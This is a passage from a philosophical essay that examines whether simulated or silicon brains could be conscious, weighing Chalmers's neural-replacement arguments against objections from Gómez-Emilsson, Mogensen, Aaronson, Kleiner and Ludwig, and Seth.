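Chalmers's second argument concerns copies that have different experiences from the original. Suppose a person sees red and the silicon copy sees blue. If surgeons replace the brain a tenth at a time, at least one step must make a difference large enough to notice, because ten unnoticeable steps can't turn red into blue. The surgeons could leave that step's neurons in place, install the chips beside them, and add a switch between the two circuits. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the person's experience "dance" between two colours, yet the person would notice nothing, because the organisation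 would stay the same.

Both arguments end with a brain that has a separate chip for every neuron, not a program on an ordinary computer. To get closer to one, Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who follow instructions. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work. If the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, he argues, the system still has the experience, though the worker doesn't share it. Supporters of integrated information theory would disagree, since they think a single processor that updates everything in turn lacks the original's causal structure. Moving to a single worker is also harder to accept than replacing neurons with chips, because the marks affect one another only when the worker reads them.

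### Parts and wholes

In *Digital Sentience*, Gómez-Emilsson objects that the argument may be circular. If a bound experience requires a physical whole, such as a coherent quantum state, there may be no separate parts for surgeons to replace.

Entanglement makes this objection precise. Chalmers's description of an organisation requires each component to have its own state, but a member of an entangled pair has no complete state of its own. Chips also couldn't always replace the members of the pair. Suppose two players in separate rooms, unable to communicate, each receive a random "yes" or "no" and must reply "yes" or "no". They win if their replies match, unless both received "yes", in which case their replies must differ. Classical players can win at most 75 per cent of the time, by always giving the same reply, while players who share entangled particles can win about 85 per cent.

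If a brain relied on correlations like these, separate classical chips couldn't reproduce its behaviour unless they exchanged extra signals. This would not refute Chalmers, who says that if silicon can't do what neurons do, no silicon copy has the same organisation, so his principle doesn't apply to it. The simulated woman might then have no experience even if the principle is true.

But there is no good evidence that brains use entanglement in this way. Pearce accepts that neurons behave classically over the milliseconds in which they fire, so a chip could do a neuron's job without being part of any superposition. On his view, replacing the neurons would destroy the bound experience, but the person would go on describing it. Pearce can accept this, but then he must also accept either that there could be people like Joe or that experience would disappear suddenly.

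An electromagnetic field is easier to replace than an entangled state, because what happens next in one small region depends only on that region and its neighbours. An engineer could in principle replace a region with a device that absorbed the waves arriving at its edge and emitted the waves that the region would have emitted. Gómez-Emilsson can answer Chalmers's objection about sudden disappearance better than most, because a single cut opens a closed loop without any new law of nature. If an experience is a closed pocket in the field, one device in the wrong place might end it at once. But if the device affected nearby neurons just as the field had, the person would go on talking about the garden. That is awkward for Gómez-Emilsson, who requires the boundary of an experience to affect what the organism does.

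*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) answers the argument without appealing to special physics. If someone gradually replaced the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, at some point it would be indeterminate whether there was still a bronze statue, but the statue would never become a bronze of anyone else. A vivid experience might be a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replaced neurons, it would similarly become less clear that the pattern still counted as *brain* activity, but it wouldn't turn into the pattern for a dimmer experience. Halfway along, there would be no fact about whether Joe had the full experience or none, so he would not be a conscious person who was wrong about his experience.

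A defender of Chalmers could ask what would happen if the surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first. One might expect Joe to keep hearing the crowd but see nothing, without knowing he was blind. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by appealing to *holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. If holism is true, Joe couldn't experience the sound alone while the brain-wide pattern still included the visual information. Mogensen points out that holism would help to explain the unity of consciousness, and that Chalmers accepts it with some caveats.

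Mogensen's reply rebuts the claim that anyone who rejects silicon minds must accept people like Joe, but it doesn't give a reason to reject silicon minds. The reply also requires consciousness to have borderline cases, so Gómez-Emilsson can't use it while he insists on hard boundaries.

### An artificial link between the hemispheres

In 2015, Gómez-Emilsson proposed on Qualia Computing to replace the corpus callosum with synthetic neurons and see whether the person's experience stays unified. This is a limited version of neural replacement.

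Suppose the patient wakes up and says she still sees one garden. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. If the artificial link delivers the same signals as the natural one, the left hemisphere will produce the same words whether she has one experience or two. Any theory on which neurons control speech predicts this report, so the report can't support one of these theories over another.

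Chalmers similarly writes that there is no point in running his own experiment with the switch, because we already know that the person will report no change. He admits that the report wouldn't be proof, but thinks it would be hard to dispute seriously. That seems to give the report too much weight, because people can undergo a change of experience without experiencing the change, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth notes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. This is known to happen when people fail to spot an alteration in a scene, though they usually aren't attending to what changes, whereas Chalmers's subject is.

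Questioning the right hemisphere separately wouldn't help much. It would also receive its usual signals, so it would point to the same pictures and press the same buttons as before. Restoring the natural link and asking the patient what she remembered wouldn't help either, because her memories would have formed from the same signals.

A report that the unity had broken down would be more informative, though the researchers would first suspect a faulty link. If every neuron on both sides received exactly its usual input, ordinary neuroscience couldn't explain a change in what the patient said. Such a change would therefore show that some physical influence was missing, perhaps a chemical or an electrical field that the synthetic neurons didn't reproduce. Finding that influence would be a discovery about the brain, but researchers would still have to show that it unified her experience and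 didn't just alter what she said about it.

### What a bag of popcorn computes

Gómez-Emilsson has two other arguments against computation as the basis of unity. The first is that what a system computes depends on an observer's interpretation, whereas whether someone is in pain does not. In *Digital Sentience*, he quotes a passage by Michael Johnson about shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some interpretation, the movements of the popcorn's molecules might match the steps of a simulated brain in pain. Johnson doubts that shaking the bag creates pain, but he argues that someone who thinks experience is computation can't rule it out, because there is no objective fact about what a physical system computes.

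Such an interpretation is easy to construct. Suppose a computer with two bits passes through the states 01, 10 and 01. Someone could photograph the popcorn at three moments and write down that the first arrangement means 01, the second 10 and the third 01. A long enough list of this kind can match the popcorn to any run of any program.

The list covers only what actually happened, whereas Chalmers requires the parts of a system to depend on one another in the right way. Suppose each of the two bits copies the other's previous value. To have this organisation, the popcorn would need a separate part for each bit, and each part's next state would have to depend on the other's present state, whether the popcorn started at 00, 01, 10 or 11. For a computer with 100 bits, the dependencies would have to hold for 2^100 possible starting states, and a bag of popcorn has no such structure.

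Aaronson replies in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* with the example of a waterfall that is said to play chess, given a suitable way of reading moves from the water. Finding the moves would take the interpreter about as much computation as playing chess without the waterfall, so the waterfall contributes nothing. By contrast, reading a move from a chess computer's screen takes hardly any computation. The popcorn also contributes nothing, because someone has to run the simulated brain to know what to put on the list.

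This is a good test of whether a system is useful for computing something, but it is less convincing for experience. Engineers can run programs on encrypted data, and the results look like noise to anyone without the key. If such a program simulated a mind, it would be odd for the experience to end when someone lost the key. Chalmers's answer works better here because it depends on how the machine's parts affect one another, not on how easily anyone can read the results.

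Some ambiguity remains even about what a real circuit computes. Suppose a gate's output has a high voltage only when both of its inputs do. The gate computes AND if a high voltage means 1, and OR if it means 0. This doesn't threaten Chalmers's principle, because an organisation doesn't include labels for the states, and both descriptions pick out the same pattern of dependence.

Deciding what counts as a component is harder. Seth discusses Derek Shiller's argument that a bucket of water might briefly mirror the organisation of a brain if someone divided the water into sufficiently contrived parts. To rule this out, Shiller suggests several restrictions, including that components must play their roles through their own causal powers. He doubts that current artificial neural networks meet these restrictions. In an ordinary simulation, a neuron may be a number in memory that does nothing until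 a processor fetches it. A rule strict enough to exclude the bucket might therefore also exclude the simulated woman. Chalmers accepts marks on paper as components, so he needs a rule that allows the marks but excludes the water.

### A computer cut lengthwise

The other argument is Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's *slicing problem*. They grant that there is a fact about what a machine computes and ask how many minds the computation produces.

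A computer could be built with gates that use water flowing through channels instead of electric current. If an engineer slid a thin wall down the middle of every channel and gate, each half would still carry enough water to work, so there would be two complete computers running the same program. If the engineer then pulled the walls out, there would be one computer again.

Suppose the program simulates the woman in the garden, and running it is enough to produce her experience. If each computer has its own experience, sliding in the walls turns one experience into two, and nine walls in each channel would make ten. The amount of water would be the same, all the computers would give the same output, and none of the ten women could tell that the others existed. If she were in pain, there would be ten times as much suffering.

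A functionalist could instead say that identical runs of a program share a single experience. But then two computers on different continents could share one experience. If a bird landed in one simulated garden and not in the other, this experience would become two, although nothing physical had divided. A third possibility is that the undivided computer already contained two experiences, one for each half of the water. In that case it might equally have contained a thousand, since there are many ways to imagine dividing the water.

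This is the boundary problem in another form. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that the number of minds would not affect anything the computers did.

The best reply is that the walls make a physical difference. Without them, extra water poured into the left side of a channel would spread to the right and could change what happened there, whereas with them each half could change without affecting the other. Chalmers's principle already depends on how parts would respond to different circumstances, so a functionalist can say that two minds need two sets of parts that can behave independently.

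That settles the cases where the walls are fully in or fully out. If the walls were full of holes, the halves would be only partly independent, and it would be unclear when a second mind began. Mogensen mentions a suggestion by Nick Bostrom that might help: the quantity of an experience can vary by degrees while its quality stays the same. A wall with holes might then produce something like 1.4 experiences of the same garden, which is hard to picture but not contradictory.

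The slicing problem also applies to brains. If someone could divide every neuron down the middle with a membrane and leave both halves working, a theory that locates experience in neural activity would also need a way to count the minds in the divided brain. The problem shows that functionalists need a rule for counting minds, but it doesn't show that a simulated mind would be made of unconnected pieces.

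### The giant lookup table

Aaronson's table lists a person's responses in every possible conversation, so it could match her side of any of them without doing anything like what her brain does. If a conversation contains 1,000 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table needs 10,000^1,000, or 10^4000, entries, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build the table, but if it existed, a machine could use it in only about 1,000 steps by following the branch for each word in turn.

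Few people think that such a table would understand the conversation or experience anything. Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that it would, because the table has no components that affect one another as neurons do. The table is a bigger problem for people such as Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, who think that the right behaviour is enough.

Aaronson suggests that the table's size may also matter. Each extra word multiplies the number of entries by 10,000, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A program that could hold the same conversations with a practical amount of memory would have to use regularities in language and in the world. That might give us good reason to credit the program, but not the table, with understanding. If so, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth matters to philosophy as well as engineering.

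This is plausible for intelligence, since it is hard to see how a compact program could discuss any subject sensibly without representing it. The case for applying it to experience is weaker. A person is a single system of a fixed size, and at that size an exponential program may take fewer steps than a polynomial one. It would be strange if only the polynomial program could have an experience because it would take fewer steps on large enough problems.

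The question matters most for a quantum mind. Suppose, against the evidence, that a person's thinking used a long quantum computation on 300 qubits. A classical computer that simulated it by storing every amplitude would have to store about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If exponential size rules out experience in the lookup table, it also rules out experience in this computer. The claim about computing power would then support the claim about realisation, because the mind's computing power would be a reason why classical machines couldn't have its experience.

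However, the table goes straight from what someone says to a stored reply, whereas the simulation works through the changes in the quantum state that produce the reply. That difference seems to matter more than size. The simulation could also add up paths one at a time, using a modest amount of memory but an absurd amount of time. It would then be slow rather than enormous, and slowness alone seems a poor reason to deny it an experience. Chalmers admits that his switch can't directly connect circuits that run at very different speeds, so his argument leaves open whether speed affects experience, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if it did.

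A better reason to exclude the simulation is that its parts don't correspond to the parts of the quantum mind. It stores or adds up amplitudes, and no separate part of it behaves like a qubit. Someone who thinks experience depends on organisation could therefore deny that the simulation has the right organisation, without relying on how long it takes to run.

### Chips that must follow their specification

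Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, use a different fact about computers. Engineers design and test processors so that nothing disturbs the intended computation. Before production, they simulate the design to check, for example, that electrons leaking through a transistor's insulation won't cause errors. After production, they test the chips themselves. Kleiner and Ludwig offer a theorem to show that this prevents AI systems on present-day chips from being conscious if consciousness is *dynamically relevant*, meaning that it makes a difference to how a system changes over time. In outline, the argument is:

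1. If consciousness is dynamically relevant, a conscious system changes in a different way from what a theory that leaves out consciousness would predict.
2. A tested chip changes exactly as its specification predicts, and the specification leaves out consciousness.
3. Therefore, nothing that runs on the chip is conscious.

The formal proof also covers differences below the level of the computation, such as those among the electrons in a transistor. Kleiner and Ludwig assume that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. If the system were conscious, any physical process that carried out the same computation would be conscious too, including one that followed the physical theory exactly. But by the first premise, no conscious process follows that theory exactly, so the system can't be conscious.

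They give reasons to take seriously the idea that consciousness is dynamically relevant, but don't claim to have established it. If consciousness made no difference to anything physical, people couldn't press a button because they had consciously seen a picture, and experiments that rely on such reports would make little sense. They also compare consciousness to a heavy box in the boot of a car. The box is dynamically relevant, unlike the colour of the seats, because a theory of driving that ignores it will predict the wrong path for the car.

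The theorem needs a much stronger premise than the example of the car suggests. In effect, the premise is that conscious brains do things that quantum theory doesn't predict. Kleiner and Ludwig assume that the scientific theories they use for comparison all agree with a more fundamental one, which they take to be quantum theory for practical purposes. They then prove that if consciousness makes a difference relative to any of these theories, it also makes a difference relative to the fundamental one. A loaded car obeys the laws of physics, and the simple theory of driving goes wrong only because it leaves out the box. That theory couldn't be used for comparison, because it disagrees with physics about where the loaded car goes.

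Most people who think that experience affects behaviour would reject this. A functionalist holds that pain is something a person's neurons do, so it can make her pull her hand away while each neuron obeys ordinary physics. Similarly, a chess program affects what appears on a screen without making any transistor violate its specification. Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson would welcome the conclusion about computers, but they also think that minds obey known physics, so they can't use the theorem to reach it. A dualist who believes that the mind acts on matter could accept it.

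Kleiner and Ludwig answer several other objections. Testing is imperfect, but they expect the remaining errors to be random, while the effects of consciousness should be systematic. A chip that used random numbers might let consciousness influence which outcome occurred, but not the odds, and they doubt that this would be enough. They also say their theorem doesn't rule out consciousness in every deterministic system, only in those that engineers have forced to follow a theory that leaves out consciousness. These replies seem reasonable, but they don't make the premise more likely.

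### Living matter

Seth defends *biological naturalism*, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He notes that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm. A simulated brain would be certain to produce experience only if computation were enough for experience. One could reply that the storm would feel wet to a simulated person, but Seth answers that this assumes the simulated person can feel things. His answer is fair, but the rain example, like Tononi and Koch's comparison with a simulated star, assumes that experience isn't like arithmetic, which a simulated calculator really does.

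Seth also doubts that chips could replace neurons. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron might have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, which suggests that a neuron's signalling isn't separate from keeping itself alive. Engineers keep software independent of the hardware that runs it, but there was no evolutionary pressure for the same separation in brains.

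These facts suggest that an accurate artificial neuron would be far harder to build than Chalmers's story implies. They don't refute his principle, which applies only to systems that have the same organisation. As Mogensen notes, the principle could be true even if only neurons and similar cells could have a brain's organisation. A simulation has an easier task than an artificial neuron because it doesn't have to detect real nitric oxide. It can store and update the concentration of the gas in each small region, as it can for an electromagnetic field.

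Seth's positive argument is that experience is closely tied to staying alive. On the theory he favours, the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and uses these predictions to keep the body within safe limits. Living cells also rebuild their own parts and maintain their own boundaries, unlike a car factory, which doesn't produce itself. Seth suspects that in a living thing there may be no clear line between the processes that matter for the mind and the material that supports them.

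This gives living things a kind of boundary that a computer lacks, since an organism actively maintains the difference between itself and its surroundings. But that boundary doesn't determine what is included in an experience. A person's liver is alive and inside her body, yet she experiences almost nothing of what it does. Each of her cells also maintains its own membrane, so the theory still has to explain why the experience belongs to her and not to the cells. Seth thinks a conscious experience combines signals from the body and the world to guide an organism's survival. This may well be the purpose of unified experience, but a robot could also combine such signals to keep itself running. His view is therefore more useful as a reason to doubt that a simulation has any experience than as an explanation of why a living person's experience is unified.

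Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a related view that they call *biological computationalism*. They accept that brains compute, but think they do it differently from digital machines. In brains, discrete events such as spikes occur within continuous processes such as the flow of ions, and molecules, cells and whole networks are too closely connected to treat separately. They argue that this way of computing saves energy and is essential to consciousness as it occurs in living things. An artificial system that computed in the same way might also be conscious, since they don't insist on biological cells.

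If Milinkovic and Aru are right about the brain, a simulation that represents each neuron as a simple switch leaves out too much. Chalmers can accept this by describing the brain in finer detail, and he already allows for replacements smaller than a neuron. A digital computer could also approximate the brain's continuous processes with errors smaller than the brain's own noise. To rule out that simulation, Milinkovic and Aru would have to explain why continuity matters to experience even when it makes no detectable difference to what the brain does.

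Researchers can at least investigate how much detail a simulation needs. Seth describes measures that test whether knowing a system's smaller details improves predictions of its large-scale activity, compared with predictions based on the large-scale activity alone. In a properly working computer, transistor details add nothing to a prediction based on the program. If molecular details improved predictions of large-scale brain activity, engineers would know to include them in the simulated woman, but they would still not know whether she experienced her garden.
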